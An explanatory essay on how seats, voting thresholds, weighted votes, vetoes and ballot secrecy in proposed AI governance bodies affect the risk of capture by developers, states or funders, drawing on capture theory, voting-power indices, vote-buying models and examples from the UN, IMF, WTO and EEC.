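# How representation rules in AI governance bodies affect capture by a single interest group

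## What capture means in a body that governs AI

AI governance bodies are organisations that make, supervise or enforce rules for artificial intelligence, especially for the most capable general-purpose systems. Every such body needs representation rules, which set who may sit on it, who chooses them, how many votes they have and which organ they sit in. These rules matter because the groups with the most at stake in the body's decisions, such as the companies that build AI systems and the governments of the countries where they do so, have the most reason to want the body on their side. A body is captured when it regularly decides in favour of one such group and against the purpose its founders gave it.

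Bodies that govern AI take several forms, some of which have only been proposed. Some are intergovernmental, with states as members, and some are national agencies. Others are self-regulatory organisations, which an industry funds or runs to make and enforce rules for itself, often under a public agency. One proposal for AI copies FINRA, which polices brokerage firms in the United States. Corporate bodies, such as a company's board of directors, also govern AI. Mixed forms are possible too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four international institutions, including a public-private partnership and a standards body whose members could be either states alone or a wider set of stakeholders. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new bodies and lists the choice between consensus and simple majority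 voting among the open questions.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern theory of capture began with ordinary industries such as trucking and oil. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article is now associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it there. Stigler saw the state's power to compel as a resource that firms compete for. They may want cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or legally enforced price-fixing. Firms usually prefer barriers to cash, because every newcomer would claim a share of a subsidy. In one of his examples, from the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds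 if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

To explain why a democracy would put up with this when the losers outnumber the winners, Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry on the argument of Olson's 1965 book, starts from the fact that everyone in a group enjoys a benefit won for the group, including those who did nothing to win it. It compares groups of two, ten and a million identical members. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that $5 million of lobbying would kill a safety rule and save an industry $100 million. If the industry has two equal firms, each saves $50 million, so either would pay for all the lobbying. With ten equal firms, each saves $10 million, which is still more than the lobbying costs. If the rule is worth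 a total of $100 million to a million members of the public, each has $100 at stake. None of them will spend $5 million to protect it, and no one person's contribution visibly affects what the others do.

Large groups can organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward only members who pay their share or penalise only those who don't. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay farmers. Consumers and taxpayers mostly lack such incentives. Olson adds that where stakes are unequal, the member with the largest stake may act alone while the rest benefit without contributing. One very large AI developer could therefore pay for lobbying that benefits all AI developers.

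Stigler's theory is stronger than some of the evidence for it. His figures on truck weights fit it fairly well. He also tried to explain when American states began to license 11 occupations, but more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

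Later work described channels of influence that Stigler had left vague. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed models of revolving doors (officials who move between the regulator and the industry), lobbying through information, coercive pressure and influence over committees. He observed that most research explicitly about capture grew out of the regulation of utilities (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Regulatory capture*). This limits how far the findings apply to AI bodies, because a water company typically deals with a public regulator on which it holds no seat, whereas an AI body might give seats to both companies and rival states.

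### Capture, influence and disagreement

Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so finding a winner isn't enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss define capture as occurring when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it, and provide evidence that the industry worked for the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

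Few cases pass, and they think the American one that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let a single new trunk airline start up since 1938. Even there, they find the industry's role hard to prove. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency.

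The definition at the head of this section differs from theirs in two ways. It covers any group, whereas theirs covers only the regulated industry, although they accept that unions or activists can also bend regulation to their own ends. It also measures decisions against the body's founding purpose, because people can check that purpose in the charter, while the public interest is open to dispute. The charter is an imperfect standard, though. If developers or a powerful state wrote it, the body can serve them without counting as captured, and critics will have to challenge the charter itself. Intent matters less when judging whether a proposed rule would make capture easier, since nobody has acted yet, but it matters when somebody accuses an existing body of being captured.

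Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say capture occurs only when industry influence leads to an outcome against the public interest. They regard some industry participation as desirable because regulators need technical knowledge. If an engineer from a developer persuades a board that a safety test measures the wrong thing, and the board adopts a better test, the developer has influenced the board without capturing it.

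A body shows signs of capture when the same group keeps winning in cases where its interest differs from the body's purpose. Losing a single vote is not evidence of capture, because people who rank the goals of regulation differently will disagree in good faith about particular decisions. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and heard 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the goals also included innovation and competitiveness. Most of the interviewees did not regard US policy on general-purpose AI as captured at that time, though many worried about the industry's influence.

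### Who could capture an AI body

An interest group here means any set of actors with a shared stake in the body's decisions. Developers are the obvious candidate because they are few and have large stakes, which on Olson's account makes them easy to organise. But they do not always want the same thing, and politics can change the balance of influence among them. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler took this as a sign that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A representation rule that gives every developer one vote could similarly give small developers more influence than they have in the market.

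A leading state has no free-rider problem because it is a single actor. A bloc of states has to hold together, but its members can trade votes across issues. Within one country, the executive (a president or cabinet) may appoint the body's members and decide whether to reappoint them. A funder can threaten to stop paying, and it may well be one of the other groups, such as the leading state, or the developers through their fees. The unorganised public is the least likely captor, though people who speak in its name are more likely captors than the public itself. Carpenter and Moss mention activists who may value safety more highly than the public does.

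### Seats, votes and organs

Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators. To get a different commission, he wrote, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. Representation rules are one way to attempt this, and they can set a body's seats, votes and organs.

A hypothetical AI board has 15 seats and sets safety rules for the most capable AI systems. Developers hold five seats, governments hold five, and members of the public who have no tie to the AI industry hold five. Every member casts one vote, and a proposal needs eight votes to pass.

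Rules on seats determine who may sit on the board and who chooses them. All 15 seats in the example are reserved, meaning that only a member of the named group may hold each one. Reserving a seat for one group is a weak safeguard against capture if another group chooses who holds it. For example, public members nominated by developers may have no formal tie to the industry but still owe it their positions.

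**Votes.** The threshold is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass, which is eight on this board. The blocking minority is the smallest number of votes that can stop a proposal. It is also eight here, because seven opponents would leave eight supporters. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, based on population, money or another measure. A member's voting power, which is how often its vote changes the outcome, can then differ greatly from its share of the votes. A double majority requires two majorities at once, for example of countries and of population.

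**Organs.** The board could count the votes of developers, governments and public members separately and let each group block a decision alone. Each group would then be a chamber. The board could also hand daily business to a small executive, under a larger council that appoints, instructs or overrules it. "Executive" here means an organ of the governance body, not the executive of a government.

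### Control and blocking

A group captures a body by control when it can regularly pass what it wants, and by blocking when it can stop what it dislikes so often that the body no longer serves its purpose. Raising the voting threshold can make control harder and blocking easier. Suppose that the 15-seat board raises its threshold from eight votes to 11. The five developers now need six allies to pass anything, up from three. But they can block any proposal without allies, because the other ten members are one vote short of the threshold.

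Stigler's industries mostly needed control. An airline that wants protection from new rivals, for example, needs a regulator that actively keeps them out. In contrast, the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak regulation of AI, or none. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens or removes rules *corrosive capture*, and they believe much of the recent debate about capture concerns this kind. It can involve control, as when a regulator issues a ruling that sets aside stricter state laws. But a group that gains from having no rules can often get what it wants by blocking alone. Until the board adopts its first safety rule, developers can do whatever the general law allows. Each failed proposal preserves that freedom, and developers never have to assemble a majority or defend a proposal of their own. Blocking may also leave less evidence, because members who expect to lose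 may not bring a proposal to a vote.

How much five blocking votes help a developer depends on what happens when the board does nothing. If developers need the board's approval before they release a new system, inaction keeps the system off the market, so the developers need eight votes and blocking power favours whoever wants fewer releases. If safety rules lapse after three years unless the board renews them, a group without the votes to repeal a rule can wait and block its renewal.

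### How a rule against one group can help another

Raising the voting threshold makes it harder for any group to control the board but easier to block proposals. Taking seats away from a suspect group can also give the remaining groups more power. Suppose the founders fear the developers, abolish their five seats and keep simple majority voting. The board now has ten members and needs six votes to pass a proposal. The five governments used to need three allies for a majority and now need one. They can also block any proposal on their own, because the other five members are one vote short of a majority.

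| Version of the board | Votes to pass | Allies a five-seat group needs to pass a proposal | Allies it needs to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seats, simple majority | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 seats, higher threshold | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 seats, no developers, simple majority | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The counts apply only if each group votes together, and five governments may not. If they are rivals, the smaller board may be safe from capture by them. Voting together is more plausible on a national board where one president appoints both the government members and the public members. On the original 15-seat board, that president would fill ten seats, two more than a majority. The five developers would be the only members the president did not appoint, and they would have too few votes to block anything.

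## How votes and thresholds turn seats into control

On the 15-seat board, a simple majority rule takes eight votes to win and eight to block. A two-thirds rule would take ten to win and six to block, and unanimity would take all 15 to win and one to block. On any board of n members with a threshold of q votes, the blocking minority is n + 1 − q, so each vote added to the threshold reduces the blocking minority by one. A threshold below a simple majority doesn't help, because with a threshold of seven, seven members could pass a rule and seven others could repeal it at the same meeting.

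These calculations hold if the threshold is a share of all seats. If the charter requires two-thirds of the votes cast, absences matter. With 12 members present, eight votes pass a measure and five block it, so the five developers could block it without the one ally they need on the full board.

### Measuring voting power

Counting seats is enough to measure control when every member has one vote, but not when members have different numbers of votes. Suppose three countries run an AI body. Country A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has one, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A can pass a proposal with either B or C, but B and C can't pass one without A because they have only 50 votes together. C's support is therefore as useful to A as B's, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

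The Banzhaf index puts a number on this. To calculate it, list every combination of members with enough votes to win, and count for each member the combinations that would lose if that member left. Call the count η. Here the winning combinations are AB, AC and ABC. A is indispensable in all three, B only in AB, and C only in AC. The index is a member's own count divided by the sum of all the counts:

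βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

A has an index of 3/5, and B and C each have 1/5. If the founders raised the threshold to 52, A and C together would fall one vote short, and the index would become 1/2 for A and B and zero for C.

The Banzhaf index is named after John Banzhaf, an American jurist who took up the problem in 1965, but Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea to a 1946 paper by L. S. Penrose. Penrose's measure divides η by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other members can vote. It equals the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome if everyone votes yes or no at random. With a threshold of 51, that probability is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Penrose's measure can be used to compare voting power under different rules, while the Banzhaf index can only compare members under the same rule.

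The Shapley-Shubik index, which dates from 1954, uses a different formula:

φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every losing combination that member i would turn into a winning one, and s is the number of members in that combination before i joins. The formula gives the share of all possible orderings of the members in which i is pivotal, meaning that i's votes bring the running total up to the threshold. Three countries can be ordered in six ways. With a threshold of 51, A is pivotal in four orderings and B and C in one each, so the index is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

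Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices rest on different ideas of power. Penrose and Banzhaf measured a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik treated a vote as a contest for a fixed prize and estimated each member's expected share. The first idea suits a body that adopts safety rules for everyone, while the second might suit one whose winning majority divides a budget or computing time among its own members.

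The textbook example of votes without power comes from the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power, although it held 5.9 per cent of the votes. With a threshold of 11, it would have had as much power as Belgium, which had twice as many votes.

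When the EEC Council acted without a Commission proposal, it needed 12 votes and the support of four of the six countries. Textbooks usually leave out the four-country requirement, as Mayer (2018) points out in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*. Germany, France and Italy had enough votes together but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Of the 32 possible combinations of the other five countries, this was the only one in which Luxembourg's vote mattered. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965.

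### Power to prevent and power to initiate

A single figure for voting power does not distinguish control from blocking. Felsenthal and Machover recommend two measures that James Coleman proposed in 1971. Power to prevent action is the probability, given that a proposal passes, that a member could have stopped it by switching sides. Power to initiate action is the probability, given that a proposal fails, that a member could have carried it by switching sides. The table applies both measures to one member of the 15-seat board, assuming everyone votes at random.

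| Votes to win | Votes to block | Proposals that pass | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 50% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 6 | 15.1% | 40.5% | 7.2% |
| 15 | 1 | 0.003% | 100% | 0.003% |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds roughly doubles each member's power to prevent action and cuts the power to initiate it by about two-thirds. It also leaves the board much less able to act. In today's EU Council, 13.2 per cent of possible combinations of members can pass a proposal, according to *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026). Different thresholds could raise this share to 20.8 per cent without changing any country's Shapley-Shubik index by more than 3.5 per cent. Founders can therefore sometimes choose thresholds that reduce deadlock with little effect on the balance of power between members.

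Bloc voting usually affects control more than a change of threshold does. Suppose the five developers always vote together and the other ten members vote at random. Under a simple majority, 94.5 per cent of the proposals the developers support pass, as do 5.5 per cent of those they oppose, so they come close to control with a third of the seats. If a proposal needs ten votes, the figures fall to 62.3 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so the developers lose much of their control but can block almost anything.

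A bloc can also give power to a member that has none alone. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* describes a case where Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settle their position by majority and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg's vote then matters as often as Belgium's. But voting as a bloc also lets a minority control a whole body. If eight members of the 15-seat board agree to vote as most of them prefer, five of the eight can decide for all 15.

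Real members do not vote at random, and the ten other members might well organise in response to a developers' bloc. Felsenthal and Machover accept that actual influence also depends on preferences, diplomacy and political weight, but they defend the random-voting assumption because it isolates the influence that the rules alone give each member. That measure is relevant to founders writing a charter, who can't know what each member will want in 20 years, but it is much weaker evidence about who runs an existing body.

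### Choosing a threshold

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed choosing a threshold by adding up two costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose when others make decisions against that person's interest. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can refuse. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold and can rise steeply near unanimity, because the last few members can hold out for concessions.

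Suppose, using invented figures, that a government on the 15-seat board expects external costs of $40 million a year if a decision needs eight votes, $20 million if it needs ten, and nothing if it needs all 15. For the same thresholds, it expects decision costs of $5 million, $10 million and $90 million. The totals are $45 million, $30 million and $90 million, so the government should prefer a threshold of ten. If bargaining cost nothing, it should prefer unanimity.

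Buchanan and Tullock's zero external cost under unanimity covers only harm from decisions the body takes. If the board fails to restrict a dangerous AI system in one country, people in another may suffer, and their government's veto cannot prevent it. Anyone who expects serious harm from inaction should add it to Buchanan and Tullock's two costs, and will then prefer a lower threshold than those two alone suggest.

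Posner and Sykes (2014) apply a similar trade-off to states in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*. They call the harm from losing votes "exploitation costs", which fall as the threshold rises because a majority can override fewer states. According to the summary in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), they predict that similar states will accept lower thresholds. Members that want much the same things have less to fear from losing a vote. Rival AI powers have a lot to fear, so they will probably insist on high thresholds or vetoes, which will let each of them block decisions.

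Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than great-power politics. They explore quadratic voting, which they admit may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon. The price of votes rises with the square of the number bought, so one vote costs one unit and ten votes cost 100. Members with strong feelings can buy more influence, but a bloc can buy the same number of votes for less, because ten allies who buy one vote each pay only ten units in total.

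The lack of enforcement gives states another reason to choose unanimity. Maggi and Morelli (2003) model an international organisation that cannot force member states to follow its decisions, and find that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. This matters for AI because a leading state that loses a vote on safety rules may ignore the result.

International organisations have moved towards consensus, under which a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. This may make decisions slower or weaker. Forethought cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations associated consensus rules with worse problem-solving. The survey measured perceptions, and Forethought describes its overview as a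 rough note that relies heavily on conversations with language models.

### Buying votes against a rival

An interest group that lacks the seats for a majority can try to buy the missing votes, either with a cash bribe or with something lawful such as a research grant or an investment in a member's country. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, show why buying more than the eight votes the group needs can be cheaper than buying only eight.

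In the model, two rival buyers compete for members' votes. The first makes its offers, and the second then has a last chance to win members back. Both know what each member wants. Members care about the payment and how they vote, but they ignore their vote's effect on the outcome.

Suppose a developer wants the 15-seat board to pass a lenient rule, the members have no views of their own, and a consumer group would spend up to $24 million to block the rule. If the developer pays only eight members, the consumer group has to win back just one, so the developer must offer each of the eight $24 million, or $192 million in total. If it pays 11 members, the consumer group has to win back four, so $6 million each is enough and the total falls to $66 million. If it pays all 15, the consumer group has to win back eight, so $3 million each is enough and the total falls to $45 million.

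A lopsided vote doesn't show that members were free of influence, since in this example a 15–0 result is the cheapest to buy. Requiring ten votes raises the price to $60 million, and requiring unanimity raises it to $360 million. The presence of a rival matters even more, because without the consumer group, token payments to eight members would be enough. If Olson is right about why large groups fail to organise, the public will often have nobody to make the counter-offer.

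Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that Groseclose and Snyder's original proof misstated a condition for bare majorities to occur. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) acknowledged the error, but argued that one of Banks's results supports their general claim that bare majorities should be rare.

Even a buyer without a rival may pay for more votes than a proposal needs. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2023), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, assume a single buyer and members who all dislike the proposal, each by an amount that only that member knows. Members compare the payment with their loss multiplied by the chance that their own vote is decisive. In one example, a proposal needs two votes from a committee of three, and each member's loss is between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing success by paying two members costs 2 in total, because each knows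 that both votes are needed. Paying all three costs only about 0.89, because each expects that the other two may pass the proposal anyway. When members vote simultaneously and the buyer pays equal bribes, the cheapest number of bribes is at least one and a half times the threshold, minus one, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. On the 15-seat board with a simple majority, the buyer would therefore bribe at least 11 members.

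### Buying votes for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives an extreme case of this logic. Suppose each of the 15 board members would lose $100,000 if a proposal passed. A buyer promises each of them $1 for a yes vote, plus $100,000 if that vote is decisive.

Each member does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If fewer than seven others vote yes, the proposal fails anyway, and if more than seven do, it passes anyway, so in both cases a yes vote earns the member a dollar. If exactly seven do, a yes vote costs the member $100,000 but earns $100,001. All 15 members therefore vote yes. Because no single vote is then decisive, the buyer pays each member only the dollar, a total of $15 for a decision that costs the members $1.5 million.

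Talking beforehand doesn't protect the members, because each still gains by voting yes whatever the others have promised. A unanimity rule does protect them, because each of the 15 yes votes is then decisive and the buyer would have to pay the full $1.5 million.

But unanimity protects only against a buyer who wants the proposal to pass. Suppose the members want a safety rule, but a developer wants to block it, and one no vote is enough to do so. The developer can make the same offer for no votes. All 15 members then vote no. Because no single vote is decisive, the developer blocks the rule for $15.

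Dal Bó's result needs strong assumptions:

- There is one buyer, and members believe its promises.
- The buyer can see how everyone voted and can pay according to the whole pattern of votes.
- Members care about money and the outcome, and attach no value to how they themselves vote.
- Members cannot make binding contracts with each other.

The article's published version, Dal Bó (2007), identifies the buyer's ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. If offers can depend only on a member's own vote, the buyer has to compensate a bare majority in full, which costs $800,000 on this board. Honest members also raise the price. If the five public members refuse all payments and the threshold is ten, the buyer needs all ten of the others, so each of their votes is decisive and the price is $1 million.

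Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly, before voting on the proposal, on whether to switch to unanimity. This rules out free capture, because members who expect such an offer can vote for unanimity and make every vote decisive. However, if any one member can force the switch, every member has a veto, and the problem of blocking returns.

Dal Bó cites, as evidence for the model, American data in which certain interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics. The ratio is weak support, because it could arise either if capture cost almost nothing or if the spending had little to do with the benefits.

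### What secret ballots change

A secret ballot makes the cheapest offers impossible, because the buyer can't tell whose vote was decisive. The buyer can still offer to pay members if the proposal passes, but then has to compensate eight of the 15 in full. But the people whom members represent can't see the votes either.

Dal Bó compares the two effects. Let θ be what a member loses if the bad proposal passes, and κ what the member loses from being blamed for it, for example a chance of reappointment. If votes are public, buying the 15-seat board costs 8(θ + κ) or 15κ, whichever is lower. If votes are secret, it costs 8(θ + κ), because constituents can't tell who voted for the proposal and so replace every member.

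With θ at $100,000 and κ at $20,000, buying the board costs $300,000 if votes are public and $960,000 if they are secret, so secrecy protects it better. With κ at $200,000, the cost is $2.4 million either way. Public voting is then the better choice, because constituents can remove the members who sold their votes and keep the others. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless members face strong pressure from well-informed constituents. An AI board's constituents would often not be well informed, since few people can judge a vote on a technical safety standard.

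Secrecy is also hard to keep on a small board. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) explains that political operatives can infer how individuals voted when the voting unit is small enough. A 15–0 result reveals every vote, and after a split vote, a buyer with one friend on the board may learn much more than the tally shows. Public voting is vulnerable when the buyer is a government, because a government can reward the representatives' constituents. A leading state might promise data centres to the countries whose representatives support it, and those representatives would then be praised at home for their votes.

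### Vetoes at the UN, the IMF and the WTO

Some organisations give particular members a veto. The United Nations Security Council has 15 members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. One permanent member can therefore block a decision alone, while seven elected members would have to withhold their votes to block one. To pass a decision, the five permanent members need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto and the other states on the supermajority.

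If we ignore abstentions, each permanent member of the UN Security Council has a Banzhaf index of 16.7 per cent and each elected member 1.7 per cent. The Shapley-Shubik index gives a far wider gap, with 19.6 per cent and 0.19 per cent. Only 2.6 per cent of possible vote combinations can pass a decision, compared with 30.4 per cent under a threshold of nine votes with no vetoes. An AI council on this model could bind most countries, but never a permanent member that objected. If the permanent members were the leading AI powers, the council would have the least power over the countries with the most capable systems.

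The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, has a voting threshold that gives the United States a veto over some decisions. Amendments and changes to members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, need 85 per cent of the total vote, so any member with more than 15 per cent can block them. The United States, with about 16.5 per cent, is the only country that can do so alone. It can therefore stop any change in quotas that would take its share below 15 per cent and end its veto. Decisions on the IMF's investments need only 70 per cent, so the United States needs allies to block them. The Executive Board seldom takes formal votes and tries to reach consensus, so the veto can influence a decision even when the United States does not use it.

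The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, makes rulings in trade disputes almost impossible to block. Under the earlier GATT system, members could adopt a panel's ruling only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted a ruling unless they all agree to reject it, which would require the winning government to reject its own victory. If the 15-seat board used this rule, known as reverse consensus, one vote would pass a proposal and 15 would be needed to stop it.

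An AI body could use a softer version, in which a safety standard from its technical staff takes effect unless ten of the 15 members reject it. Developers would then need five allies to block a standard. They would also have much more reason to influence the staff who draft it.

Blocking can move to another stage, as it did at the WTO. Appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, still needed an ordinary consensus. The United States blocked them, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing anyway.

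## Votes by population, by country and by contribution

An intergovernmental AI body can allocate votes by population, give each country one vote, or allocate votes by financial contribution. Weighting votes by population favours the most populous states, and weighting them by contribution favours the countries that pay the most. Equal votes favour blocs of small states and anyone who can win their support.

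### Votes by population

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's population in mid-2025 at 8.23 billion, with 1,464 million people in India, 1,416 million in China and 347 million in the United States. If a world AI body gave out votes in proportion to population, India would hold 17.8 per cent, China 17.2 per cent and the United States 4.2 per cent. These three and Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would together hold 51.2 per cent, so seven countries could form a simple majority. If the threshold were two-thirds, India and China could together block any proposal.

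If votes were allocated by population, the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, would have less than a quarter as many votes as China. It would probably refuse to join, and the body would then have no authority over those developers.

Mixing population weights with economic output can make them more acceptable to rich countries. *Harnessing AI*, a proposal for a global assembly on AI and digital communications, bases votes mainly on population and GDP because countries differ so much in power, literacy and AI capability. The IMF estimates that in 2025 the United States produced about 26 per cent of world output, China 17 per cent and India just under 4 per cent. Compared with counting population alone, giving population and output equal weight would shift votes to the United States, mostly from India. China would then hold roughly 17 per cent of the votes, the United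 States 15 per cent and India 11 per cent.

### One vote for each country

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so 97 votes make a majority of the membership. The 97 least populous members together have about 283 million people, which is under 4 per cent of the world's population and fewer than the United States has. A two-thirds majority would take 129 countries, but the 129 least populous still have less than 9 per cent of the world's people.

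Large states can lose by a wide margin when each country has one vote and none has a veto, as in the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). But the panel studies AI and does not regulate it, so the vote is poor evidence that a body with equal votes could impose safety rules on an unwilling power.

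Small countries do not automatically agree on AI policy, and an outsider may organise them more easily than they can organise themselves. Suppose a leading state could win a government's vote with aid worth $10 per inhabitant, a figure invented for illustration. With one vote per country, winning the 97 smallest countries would cost about $2.8 billion. With votes weighted by population, winning the seven largest would cost about $42 billion.

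Governments seem to pay for votes. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average while the country held an elected seat on the UN Security Council. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events. This pattern fits vote buying well, but it does not show that the aid changed any particular vote.

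Equal votes can also discourage powerful states from joining. Forethought tentatively links the absence of the United States from the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, to other countries' refusal to accept weighted voting there.

### Votes by contribution

The IMF and the World Bank tie votes largely to money. The quotas behind most IMF votes also set how much each member pays in. A formula guides them:

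quota share ≈ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of 60 per cent output at market exchange rates and 40 per cent output adjusted for local prices. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are holdings of gold and foreign currency. The exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small economies, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. Governments negotiate the actual quotas, which can differ a lot from the formula's results.

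The IMF also gives each country the same number of "basic votes", which together make up about 5 per cent of all votes. With some 190 members, each country's basic votes are about 0.03 per cent of the total, which matters to a tiny island state but makes little difference to other members.

At the World Bank's main lending arm, votes follow shares in the bank's capital, again with basic votes of about 5 per cent. When the bank began, shareholdings roughly matched what countries were paying. Forethought quotes a criticism that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their current costs. An AI body would face this problem sooner if its costs or its members' AI industries changed quickly. Borrowing countries complain that they are underrepresented and that loans favour governments friendly with the creditors. If loans do favour those governments,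 that is close to capture by funders.

MIGA, the World Bank Group's agency for insuring foreign investment, adds "parity votes" so that developed and developing countries have equal vote totals. Neither group can then win a simple majority without some support from the other, however much either group pays.

At both institutions, small countries share an executive director, who can't split the group's votes. If four countries with 1 per cent of the votes each share a director and one disagrees with the other three, the director casts the dissenting country's 1 per cent against its wishes.

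Weighting votes by contribution can make one funder dominant even in a small group of powerful members. In ITER, an international project to develop nuclear fusion, the EU has about 45 per cent of the votes, and the other six members (China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) have roughly 9 per cent each. On a simple majority vote, the EU would need only one ally to win, and the other six could outvote it only if they all voted together. ITER requires unanimity for the budget, changes to cost sharing, new members and several other matters, so the EU's larger share of votes matters less on those decisions.

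If contributions are voluntary, a funder can also buy more votes directly. Suppose an AI body has a budget of $1 billion a year and a leading state pays $400 million of it. If the others don't pay more, it can reach a majority by adding just over $200 million. A cap on any one member's share of the votes would prevent this. The charter should also state whether payments by a country's AI companies count towards its contribution, because otherwise developers could pay to give a friendly government more votes.

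Despite these risks, founders sometimes have good reasons to weight votes by contribution. Forethought finds that this makes powerful states more willing to join, but leaves weaker states more exposed to exploitation and may reduce compliance. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which weights votes by contribution, attracted the United Kingdom and the Netherlands even though they hold only about 3 and 1 per cent of the votes. Governments may accept such a small share of the votes more readily in a bank than in a body that regulates AI.

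### Penrose's square-root rule

L. S. Penrose argued in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946) that allocating votes by population gives people in large countries too much influence. He proposed that a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population. Allocating votes in that proportion comes close to achieving this when a body has many members and none is dominant.

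In this argument, citizens vote at home, and a representative then casts the country's votes as the majority wished. If n citizens vote by tossing coins, the chance that one person's vote decides the national result is about √(2/πn). That is 1 in 1,250 in a country of a million voters, and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. The larger country has 100 times as many voters, but each has a tenth of the chance of being decisive. Ten times the voting power in the international body would therefore give its citizens the same influence as those of the smaller country, while 100 times the voting power would give each of them ten times as much.

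If the 193 UN members had votes in proportion to the square root of their population, rather than to population itself, India's share would fall from 17.8 to 4.6 per cent, and a majority would take about 36 countries instead of seven. The table compares the systems, using the IMF's published voting shares to represent votes by contribution.

| Basis for votes | India | China | United States | Fewest countries that make a majority |
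|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17.8% | 17.2% | 4.2% | 7 |
| Square root of population | 4.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | about 36 |
| One vote per country | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 97 |
| Contribution (IMF) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 16.5% | 9 |

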